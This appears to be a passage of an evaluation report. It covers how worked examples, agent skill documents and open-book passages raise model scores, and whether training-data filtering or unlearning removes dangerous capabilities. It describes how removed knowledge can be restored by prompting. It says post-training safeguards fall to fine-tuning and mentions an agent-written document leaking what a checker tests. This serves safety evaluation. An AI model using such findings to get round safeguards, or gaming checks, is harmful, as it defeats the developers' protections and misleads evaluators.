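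The order of the examples also affected scores. As the number of examples grew, order made less difference on the sorting tasks but more on the reasoning tasks. Arranging 64 examples so that each led smoothly to the next raised the score on one mathematics task by up to 5.4 points. Testing with only one random order may therefore give a misleading score.

### Arithmetic with altered rules

A test of whether examples can teach a rule needs a rule that contradicts what the model already knows. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changes how arithmetic works in simple sums. One of its nine alterations reverses the digits of every number before the calculation and reverses the result afterwards. Then 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322, and the correct answer is 223. The model gets a set of such sums with their answers and has to solve a new one.

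The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, the prompt stated the rule in words and contained no examples.

| Model | No examples | 8 | 64 | 512 | Rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9 | 61.4 | 64.3 | 65.2 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 47.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 51.1 | 81.7 |
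| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 16.9 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.9 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 8.8 |

The scores of about 20 per cent with no examples don't reflect any skill, because the altered rule gives the ordinary answer in roughly a fifth of the questions. So GPT-5 went from having no skill with the altered rule to solving most of the problems, and eight examples were enough for most of the gain. O'Brien and colleagues say the score levels off at around 32 examples, although it rose another four points between 64 and 512. The two smallest models learned essentially nothing from the examples, however many they got.

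Most models did better with the rule stated in words than with 512 examples, whereas example sentences helped more than explanations with Kalamang. The two results are compatible, because a short sentence can fully describe how to swap two digits but can't supply the vocabulary of a language. Unlike most models, GPT-5 did slightly better with 512 examples than with the rule, and it reached 96.4 per cent when given both.

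Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, put a number on this trade-off. Suppose a model has a description and n examples, and would need n* examples to make equally small errors without the description. The description is then worth

n* − n

examples. They worked this out for an ideal statistical predictor that has to estimate five unknown numbers from noisy data. A trustworthy description that gave each number to within about 0.1 was worth 106 examples. If there was a one-in-ten chance that the description belonged to some other task, it was worth fewer than five, and making it more precise barely helped. Once the predictor had also seen 100 examples, the same doubtful description was worth 83.5, because the examples showed whether it applied.

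That result is for an idealised problem, but it suggests why a manual and a few solved cases may work much better together than either does alone. An attacker who finds a protocol on an anonymous forum can't be sure that it is right, and a few solved cases would help the model check it. Nguyen and colleagues also tested language models on the same problem. All of them made too little use of a precise description when they answered without reasoning, but most came close to the ideal with it.

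Fine-tuning did badly on the altered arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,500 sets of eight examples for each alteration to try to teach it to infer rules in general. Accuracy rose by as much as 60.6 points on the training problems but fell by 21.4 points on new problems with swapped digits. The only clear success was the rule that flips the sign of the answer. This was one small model, but the result is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning will always reveal at least as much as a prompt.

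### Curves that rise and then fall

Bertsch and colleagues saw almost no harm from adding examples, but several later studies did. In *AdapShot*, Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B between 0 and 1,024 examples. On a task that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the model got 20.3 per cent right with no examples, 54.1 with 8, 78.0 with 256 and 66.7 with 1,024. On a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, it peaked at 48.3 per cent with 256 examples and dropped to 23.2 with 512.

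On school word problems, the score fell from 45.6 per cent with no examples to 30.5 with 8, then rose to 45.0 with 256 and 58.1 with 512. A tester who compared only zero and eight examples would have concluded that examples lower the score, and would have missed the best score, which was 12.5 points higher than the score with no examples.

Hu and colleagues found the same rise, peak and decline in four small models from different developers. They then tested versions of Qwen2.5 built for a million tokens of context, and scores dropped sharply beyond 900 examples. Llama 3 8B also got worse at altered arithmetic after 128 examples.

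One cause is the length of the prompt. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers padded a prompt containing a good example, either by repeating that example or by adding unrelated ones. Both kinds of padding helped at first, but as the prompt grew, the score eventually fell below the model's score with no examples, even when the padding only repeated the good example.

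It is unclear how far this applies to the strongest models. Much of the evidence comes from the Qwen2.5 family, which may be unusual. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) tested several models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Qwen2.5-7B was the best of them with 4 examples and the worst with 128, and no other model showed this reversal. In the arithmetic tests, GPT-5 was still improving at 512 examples. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-6.1-Terra, on the unfamiliar task of tracking positions in a network of fruit names. The model passed 80 per cent with 32 examples without writing out any reasoning, but the test did not go beyond 32.

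### Familiar tasks and new rules

On tasks a model already knows, examples mostly show it what kind of answer the tester wants. In Ou and colleagues' results, a model that scored 20 per cent on yes-or-no questions was probably giving many answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept, since a coin toss would get half of them right. The first 30 points or so of its improvement may have come only from learning to answer in the right form. Bertsch and colleagues saw something similar when they tested two of the strongest models of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on the 151 kinds of request. Accuracy levelled off early, and part of the gain came from the models no longer making up category names.

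One or two examples may be enough for this. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), models rated how hard texts were to read. The first example for each level improved their ranking of the texts. Later examples didn't improve it further, though exact ratings kept getting more accurate. The first example helped the ranking much less when the model already reasoned before answering.

Honda and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's scores fell when it was given hundreds of examples in competition mathematics, school word problems or graduate-level science questions, all subjects it knew well. This was partly because it made more formatting errors. On eight puzzle-like tasks, however, its average score rose from 87.1 per cent with 8 examples to 91.0 with 100 or 150. That gain overstates how much the method helps in general, because Honda and colleagues chose those eight tasks on the basis that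 many examples helped on them.

They also had GPT-4.1 read all the examples and write a short "cheat sheet" for the task. With the sheet and two examples, it scored 90.0 per cent using about 2,000 tokens of input, compared with 42,000 for the full set. The same sheets helped Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on most of the tasks. So one person with a large collection of solved cases could condense it into a page or two that others could use without the collection.

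A model's score can level off while the examples still contain more to learn. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models rows of data with the column names removed, so that general knowledge was little help. GPT-5 mini's score rose only from 57.8 to 62.5 per cent as the number of examples increased from 8 to 512. A random forest, a standard statistical method, went from 59.1 to 77.7 per cent on the same data, so the additional examples did contain useful information. Dong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on about three million artificial tasks of this kind, and its score with 512 examples rose from 60.1 to 75.3 per cent. The training on artificial documents described earlier had a similar effect.

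### How many examples to test

Nobody has a reliable way to predict which tasks need many examples. *MIR-Bench* (2025) tested 15 models with between 4 and 2,048 examples and found that neither the type nor the difficulty of a problem was enough to predict this. Honda and colleagues recommend a trial on a small sample of each new task.

An evaluator should therefore test several numbers of examples, such as 0, 8, 32, 128, 512 and as many as fit in the context window, and report the best score along with the whole curve. Testing only with no examples would have missed nearly everything GPT-5 could do with altered arithmetic. Testing only with a full window would have given Qwen2.5-7B less than half of its best score on the multiple-choice mathematics. The evaluator should also turn reasoning on, present the examples in more than one order, and read the failures from the test with no examples.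 If most of them are correct answers in the wrong form, the model already had the ability and that test failed to measure it.

Picking the highest of several scores introduces an upward bias, because each score is partly luck. On 100 questions, a model that gets half of them right will often score five points above or below its true rate. To avoid this bias, the evaluator can choose the number of worked examples using practice questions, then measure the score on fresh ones. The extra runs take little effort relative to the importance of a release decision, and an attacker can also try different numbers of examples.

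## How much do instruction documents raise scores on professional tasks?

The manuals and worked examples described so far were included directly in a model's prompt. An AI agent, which works through a task by running commands and editing files, can instead open a document when it needs one. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a format for such files. A file in this format, called a skill document, contains reusable instructions for a class of tasks and sometimes scripts.

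### How an agent finds and loads a skill document

A skill document is a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a short description, then explains how to do a task. The folder may also contain scripts, templates and reference material.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* that the harness first shows the model only the names and descriptions of the available documents. If a document looks relevant, the agent loads its instructions, then opens its scripts and reference files only when it needs them. A large library therefore takes up little of the context window until the agent starts reading.

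*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skill documents in spring 2026, including some duplicates between sources. The median instruction file is about 1,200 tokens long, or roughly two pages.

### 87 tasks, with and without documents

Li and colleagues built their benchmark from 87 tasks in eight professional fields, such as picking out earthquakes in seismic records and filling in court forms. Each task runs in an isolated computing environment with instructions, data files and a program that checks the result, so scoring doesn't rely on a model's judgment. They estimate that a specialist without AI help would need more than an hour for all but six of the tasks, and more than four hours for 28.

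They tested 18 pairings of a model with a harness, such as GPT-5.5 in Codex, both from OpenAI. Each pairing tried every task three times with the skill documents and three times without, for 9,396 runs in total. Nothing else changed between the two conditions, so the difference in scores is a document gain as defined earlier.

The comparison would mean little if the documents contained the answers, so contributors had to write the documents independently of the tasks, from public material or their own professional experience. Each document had to apply to a whole class of problems and could not include a task's file names, constants or expected outputs, or a sequence of commands that solves the task. An automated agent looked for violations, and human reviewers checked each submission. The task instructions did not specify which document to use.

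*MIND-Skill* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating skill documents automatically, uses similar criteria for what to include. A good document keeps procedures that are hard to guess without experience, such as requesting more pages of results until one comes back empty. It leaves out anything that the task instructions already imply or that the writer could know only from having seen the solution.

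The SkillsBench team's choice of tasks and documents probably increased the gain. Reviewers rejected tasks on which the documents made no measurable difference. They also selected documents from the top quarter for quality, which averaged 10.1 on a 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skill documents in general. The benchmark therefore estimates how much good documents help on tasks that call for them. This estimate is still useful for assessing misuse, though some actors will have only poor documents.

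### From 33.9 to 50.5 per cent

The average pass rate rose from 33.9 per cent without documents to 50.5 per cent with them, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. About 5 per cent of runs earned partial credit, but counting only fully solved runs shows a similar gain, from 31.3 to 47.7 per cent. All 18 pairings improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

| Model | Harness | Without documents | With documents | Gain (points) |
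|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | OpenHands | 33.4% | 54.0% | 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
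| MiniMax M3 | OpenHands | 29.7% | 53.0% | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenHands | 26.9% | 50.1% | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | OpenHands | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenHands | 33.5% | 47.2% | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenHands | 27.5% | 44.7% | 17.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | OpenHands | 22.8% | 41.7% | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenHands | 29.9% | 41.4% | 11.5 |
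| MiniMax M2.7 | OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

The models here could already do about a third of the work without the documents, whereas almost nothing in CL-bench was solvable without them. The documents still made a large difference on some tasks. In one, the agent must use US government streamflow records to identify stations at risk of flooding. Without documents, agents tended to invent their own cut-off or fit the wrong statistical distribution, and 1 run in 54 passed. The skill document specified the US Geological Survey's standard distribution and the software functions for fitting it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5 per cent.

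Other teams have also found gains. Cheng and colleagues ran the same 87 tasks in nine pairings and measured gains of 4.6 to 19.5 points. With documents, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 54.0 per cent in their runs but 66.5 per cent in the original study, so details of the set-up that neither team isolated must affect scores. *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) reports an average rise from 45.0 to 56.8 per cent on a separate set of tasks, many of them in design software. The largest gains, of 30 to 40 points, came in the game engine Unreal Engine 5, where agents without documents rarely built even a minimal scene.

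Gains in SkillsBench also varied by field.

| Field | Gain (points) | Without documents | With documents | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
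| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that documents help most where training data contains little about the procedures, and least in fields that models already know well, such as programming. That is plausible, but each of these fields has few tasks, and they treat the figures for media and cybersecurity as only descriptive.

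The 18.9-point gain in cybersecurity, the figure that would interest a safety evaluator most, comes from just two of the seven tasks. The pass rate rose from zero to 81.5 per cent on detecting intrusions and from 1.9 to 61.1 per cent on auditing software dependencies. On the other five tasks it fell by an average of about 1.7 points. Most of the seven tasks are also defensive, such as repairing known flaws, so the gain can't be used to estimate how much an attack manual would help an attacker. The rest of the benchmark doesn't test dangerous skills either, since all 87 tasks are legitimate professional work.

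### A threshold at 50 per cent

Suppose a developer promised extra safeguards for any model that passes half of a set of dangerous tasks, and SkillsBench stood in for that set. Only one of the 18 pairings reaches that threshold without documents (GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, at 51.5 per cent), but eleven reach it with them. If the developer tested only without documents, ten pairings that reach the threshold with them would not get the extra safeguards.

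Each score comes from 261 runs, which gives a margin of error of about six points either way near 50 per cent. Six of the eleven scored between 50.1 and 54.1 per cent, so some of them might fall below 50 per cent if tested again. The other five scored 58.4 per cent or higher, which is above 50 per cent by more than the margin of error.

The gain from documents varies too much between models for the developer to test without them and reliably estimate each score by adding the average gain of 16.6 points. That method would put GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 49.3 per cent, just under the threshold, when it reached 58.4 per cent with documents. It would put Gemini 3.5 Flash at 57.7 per cent, when it reached only 48.2 per cent.

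Documents can also change how models rank. In OpenHands without documents, Claude Opus 4.8 leads GLM 5.1 by 45.7 per cent to 32.7. With documents, GLM leads by 58.4 to 54.1, even though Anthropic trained its Claude models with the skill format in mind. GLM's 4.3-point lead could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the loss of Claude's 13-point lead. A regulator with time to examine only one of the two models would choose differently depending on which test results it saw.

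A test without documents can also miss differences between harnesses. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0 per cent in Claude Code and 42.1 in OpenHands without documents, but 61.2 and 53.1 with them. Agents sometimes failed to open the documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened one in 90 per cent of its runs in Gemini CLI but in only 54 per cent in OpenHands. In the OpenHands runs where it opened one, it passed 68.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent overall. Those runs may have involved easier tasks, but the measured gain could still understate the gain for a user who pastes the instructions directly into the prompt. Differences in how often agents opened documents don't explain Opus 4.7's higher score in Claude Code, because it opened them slightly less often there than in OpenHands.

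### Documents that agents wrote for themselves

If an expert's document only recorded what a model already knew, the model should be able to write an equally effective one. Li and colleagues tested this with three pairings. An agent first read the task and wrote skill documents for it without solving it. A new session then attempted the task with only those documents.

All three pairings scored lower than with no documents. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code fell from 43.0 to 34.9 per cent, GPT-5.5 in Codex from 46.8 to 35.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI from 36.0 to 24.5. The losses were 8.1 to 11.5 points, whereas documents written by experts had raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8.

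The researchers read through individual runs and found causes other than experts supplying knowledge the models lacked. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the agent never opened the documents. In Claude Code, the agent wrote documents and solved tasks in the same workspace, and on one task the writing took over before the agent had delivered an answer.

Missing knowledge may have played a part in a task about finding the mass of a scanned object. The agent's document stated that the coordinates were in millimetres, and two later runs relied on this and got the mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The expert's document had warned against that assumption. Even this case is doubtful, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the check to accept the millimetre reading too. The clearest success came from a leak, in which the agent wrote its document inside the environment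 where the check would run, and the document listed the page elements that the check tested for.

These causes don't fully explain the losses either. An unopened document can't help, but it shouldn't lower the score by 11 points, and the researchers had picked runs with extreme differences. The experiment shows that having a model write its own instructions is a poor substitute for testing it with an expert's, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model knew.

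### Taught, reminded or told what the checker wants

In the flood task, the document seems to have reminded the models of a method they already knew. The Geological Survey's method is public and widely used, so the models had probably read about it in training but failed to choose it. In other tasks, the document may have taught the agent something new, and SkillsBench cannot distinguish teaching from reminding.

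Part of the gain may also come from documents that reveal what the checker tests. In the ten tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues noticed that some documents specified the exact file format that the checker inspected, or a property that it tested. The leakage rules allow this because the advice applies to a whole class of tasks. Such advice would help an attacker only where the real job has the same requirement.

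SkillsBench also did not control for the effect of the extra text itself. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes an experiment that did, using "placebo" documents of similar length on irrelevant subjects. Documents that an automatic keyword search picked from a large library never did better than the placebo. The correct document was decisive only when the model lacked the knowledge in it. To ensure that the model lacked it, the experimenters invented conventions that appeared nowhere else. This is good evidence that a model can learn from a skill document, at least when it is given the right one.

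Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, come closer to the opposite view. They compared runs with and without skill documents and had a language model label how each document had affected the work. According to these labels, the document provided a procedure to follow, such as an order of steps or a list of checks, in 65.7 per cent of cases, and supplied facts the agent lacked in only 4.5 per cent. However, they had produced the documents by summarising agents' earlier runs, so the documents were unlikely to contain an expert's knowledge. A procedure can also be new to a model even if every fact in it is familiar.

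A small comparison by Jiang and colleagues suggests that better general prompts close little of the gap between working with and without a document. They should close much of it if documents mostly remind models of what they already know. On 26 command-line tasks, the pass rate was 47.7 per cent with a short plan drawn from the task instructions and 79.2 per cent with a skill document made from successful earlier runs. Those runs came from the same tasks, so the document may have included parts of the solution.

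### When documents lower scores

Ordinary public documents raise scores far less than the selected ones in SkillsBench. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 98 public skill documents for software engineering and wrote ten programming jobs to fit each one. Across 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6 per cent without the document to 76.9 per cent with it. Four documents raised scores significantly, two lowered them and 92 had no detectable effect.

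Even those six may overstate the effect, because 98 tests at the usual significance level would produce about five significant results by chance. The two largest effects are more convincing, since each had the same direction in all four pairings of model and harness. A document about a library for reading configuration settings raised scores by 17.7 points. All 40 runs with the document used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 runs without it. A document about running several operations at once in Python lowered scores by 17.0 points.

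The jobs also came with detailed acceptance criteria, so the agents had much of the guidance they needed before opening any document. This may help explain why the average gain was much smaller than the 11.6 points for software engineering in SkillsBench.

Han and colleagues traced some of the losses to agents copying templates too closely. In one job, the agent had to put four files in a folder named "ci". Without a skill document, it did so and passed all 16 checks. When given one, it used the folder name from the document's template instead, and 14 checks failed because the files were in the wrong place. The work itself may have been good, so such a failure gives a safety evaluator reason to inspect the output before concluding that the model couldn't do the job.

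A document can also lead an agent to try a method it can't carry out. One SkillsBench task is to schedule examinations, and its documents recommend a demanding kind of mathematical optimisation. Cheng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without the documents and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed every run with the same documents, and in one run it switched to a simpler method when the optimisation failed. On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same documents helped some pairings and hurt others, although with only three runs each, some of those differences must be due to chance.

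Loading too much text can also lower scores. *EconSkills* (2026) tested an agent that looks up economic data on live websites. The agent succeeded on 28.1 per cent of tasks with no skill documents, 28.3 per cent with five selected by a search, and only 11.4 per cent with the whole library of 50 loaded. In SkillsBench, tasks with four or more documents gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 or 19 for tasks with fewer. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points. Harder tasks may need more documentation, so length may not have caused these smaller gains.

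A document's effect on scores also depends on its source. Skill documents that Jiang and colleagues distilled from five successful runs raised the pass rate of GPT-5.3-Codex on a set of SkillsBench tasks from 50.8 to 72.5 per cent. Documents distilled from five failed runs lowered it from 50.8 to 45.0 per cent.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) concludes that the gains from instruction documents shrink substantially when agents must search for them in large, general-purpose collections. Cheng and colleagues tested this on the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single document. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 36.2 per cent without that document and 49.3 per cent with it. When given the public document that another model had ranked as most relevant, it passed 42.0 per cent. The score rose to 46.4 per cent when they instead chose from the five top-ranked public documents by checking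 how many of the task's required steps each one covered.

An evaluator who tried only the public document that looked most relevant would therefore have measured less than half of the available gain for GPT-5.5. In the same experiment, that document lowered the score of a weaker pairing, Qwen3.5-27B in the OpenCode harness, from 17.4 to 14.5 per cent, while the better choice raised it to 20.3 per cent.

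## Does removing dangerous knowledge from training remove the capability?

Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. They can filter the training data by deleting documents on a dangerous subject before training begins. Or they can train on everything and then adjust the weights until the model no longer answers questions on the subject, which researchers call unlearning.

Mild filtering of training data is common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training text, and promises filters for individual harms in future. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues noted that several makers of leading models had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filter worked.

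*LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning as removing what a model learned from one set of data, the forget set, while keeping its performance on another, the retain set. Ideally, the result would be indistinguishable from a model trained only on the retain set. That is usually impossible to verify, so researchers compare the two models' scores instead. LUNAR's own method steers the model, on forget-set questions, towards the internal state in which it replies that it cannot answer. When asked for the date of a contract between two invented companies, the treated model replied that it could not determine the date. A test of the model alone would count that as successful forgetting, but the reply doesn't show whether the model could read the date from a copy of the contract.

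Both approaches can lead people to conclude that a model is safe because it fails a knowledge test. The University of Oxford (2025) said in its headline announcing the *Deep Ignorance* study that filtered data stops openly available models from performing dangerous tasks. In the earlier notation, this means treating a low s(M, none) as proof that s(M, D) is low for every document D.

### A tiger is a big striped cat

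Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning*, a short Google DeepMind paper, that this conclusion fails even when the removal is perfect. They divide knowledge into axioms, the smallest facts, and theorems, the concepts built from them. Their example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra.

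Suppose a developer bans the topic of tigers and erases the concept from a model completely. The model still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes, so if a user types that a tiger is a big striped cat, it can reason about tigers again. The developer could erase stripes too, but then the model would also lose zebras, which the developer didn't want to ban. A developer who wants a model to help with school chemistry but not with explosives faces the same conflict.

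Let M be the original model, M′ the model after unlearning, and x a question about the removed subject. Shumailov and colleagues claim that a user can find a prompt for which

M′(prompt + x) ≈ M(x).

The argument also applies to filtering. At best, unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that never saw the material. A perfect filter produces the same result, and that model still has the concepts of cats and stripes. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also screen prompts and answers for attempts to bring the knowledge back. They expect this screening to be imperfect, because the harm in a request often depends on its context. Training the model to treat a subject as forbidden can also help a malicious user, who can learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

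Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiment to support this argument. It depends on the model reasoning well enough to use the definition, and they concede that some tasks are not perfectly solvable from a description. A tiger can be defined in one sentence, but a laboratory procedure may take hundreds of steps and depend on judgments that nobody wrote down. On CL-bench, GPT-5.1 solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks, even with all the necessary information in the prompt. A crude filter may also delete some of the basic concepts that the definition relies on, if the developer accepts losing some harmless knowledge. Developers therefore have to measure whether a passage restores a removed ability.

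### Training a model without the dangerous papers

To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions. They tried to filter out knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

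The filter used a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 scientific papers on the sensitive topics. The strong version deleted every document that contained two or more of these terms, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. A weaker version did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those the classifier labelled harmless. Of the versions whose computing needs were estimated, the most demanding used the classifier throughout and added less than one per cent to the computing needed for training.

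On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of the target material, but only about half of what it caught was target material. The list includes terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics", so it also removed a lot of harmless biology.

It was hard to test whether a model lacked the knowledge, because many questions in the standard benchmark, WMDP-Bio, can be answered without it. The benchmark has 1,273 questions with four options each, and a program that always picks the longest option scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Three other language models all chose the right answer to 405 of the questions when shown only the options. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405. They also used a second format, called cloze, in which the model never sees the options together. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and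 takes the most probable. Random guessing also scores 25 per cent in this format.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge and reasoning (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

In the cloze format, the filtered models scored at about the level of chance. In multiple choice they scored about ten points above chance, perhaps because comparing the options still gives clues to the answer. To check whether the filter had only deprived the models of practice with multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weaker-filter model on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points and the gap remained, so the filtered models do seem to lack the knowledge. However, the unfiltered model's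 cloze score was only 11 points above chance, so there was not much knowledge for the filter to remove.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 24,453 papers about the sensitive topics. This ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and took around 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. Safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, O'Brien reports that the filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model, even though the papers included some that the benchmark's makers had used to write the questions.

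### The same models with the abstract in the prompt

For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the same collection of papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from them. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it. The models then answered the questions closed-book, with no passage, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

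The filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the abstract. Filtering had held up through 300 million tokens of further training, but it did not stop a model from using a paragraph that contained the answer. Safeguards added after training made the filtered models much less able to use such passages, though no combination in the study withstood every attack.

Evaluators often treat fine-tuning as a stronger way to bring out a capability than prompting, since it can draw on far more text than a prompt can hold. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers arguing that a model that withstands many kinds of tampering probably "fundamentally lacks neural circuitry for harmful behaviors". A developer could base a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) on that claim, but the open-book result undermines it for any user who has documents. A developer who tested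 these models only by fine-tuning them would have been reassured too soon, and testing them with a single abstract would have revealed the mistake.

One likely reason is that fine-tuning has to store facts in the weights so that the model can recall any of them later, while a prompt supplies the one fact that the question needs. This also makes the comparison a bit unfair, because the fine-tuned models answered the benchmark's questions from memory, while the open-book models answered a different, easier set with the answer in the prompt. But an attacker will use whichever method works, so evaluators should try both, especially on a filtered model, because the filter was built to lower the closed-book score.

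### Reading an answer and carrying out a procedure

The open-book test is weaker evidence of dangerous skills than it seems. Its questions were designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a model could pass by finding the right phrase and matching it to an option, which the first section calls copying. Passing doesn't show that a filtered model could follow a long protocol, notice that a step had gone wrong and recover. These models could not have taken a test of those skills, because O'Brien and colleagues trained them on stretches of 2,048 tokens, enough for an abstract but not for a manual, and gave them no training as chatbots or agents.

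Filtering training data might weaken a model's ability to carry out procedures more than its ability to read documents. The Tarn 40 manual's instruction to bleed the hydraulic line "in the usual way" was enough for a model trained on many descriptions of such lines. A model trained on none would need the manual to spell out every step that its author took for granted. So filtering may well block the gains that come from reminding while leaving those that come from teaching and copying. This is a guess, since the open-book test didn't separate these kinds of gains. A user could also add a textbook chapter to fill in the background, though models tend to use longer prompts less well.

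Filtering a subject out of the training data is unlikely to remove a model's general ability to use documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. They contrast it with toxic language, which models can produce without precise knowledge and which filtering has not reliably prevented. A model can learn to follow written instructions from many kinds of documents, including recipes, contracts and software guides, which remain in the training data when virology papers are deleted. If a developer later trains the model to use documents better, the filter may become less protective.

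### Filtering word by word

Deleting whole documents removes harmless text along with the target and misses fragments in documents about other subjects. Those fragments can be enough for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early model GPT-2 trained on English documents with only scattered French phrases, yet its developers could get basic French from it with a suitable prompt.

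Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of related subjects such as biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could see these tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters this way.

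The effect on unaided knowledge was large. With the blank marker, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American. One of their free-response answers began with the claim that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

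Rathi and Radford found that when a prompt contained medical terms, the filtered models repeated them but almost always misused them. This counts against the tiger argument, at least for small models. If filtering also removes the basic knowledge that a definition depends on, a model may be unable to use the definition. However, a question that mentions a disease gives a model much less information than a chapter that explains it, and a model with 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by current standards.

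Rathi and Radford say that filtering might work less well on much larger models. A sufficiently capable one might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip past the filter, or from a few examples that a search tool places in its context. They believe filtering would still be a useful safeguard. In their experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but they measured unaided knowledge and how much fine-tuning would restore it. Larger models also tend to be better at learning from a prompt, as the experiments with arbitrary labels showed. If both trends continue, the gap between a filtered model's closed-book and open-book scores could widen as models improve.

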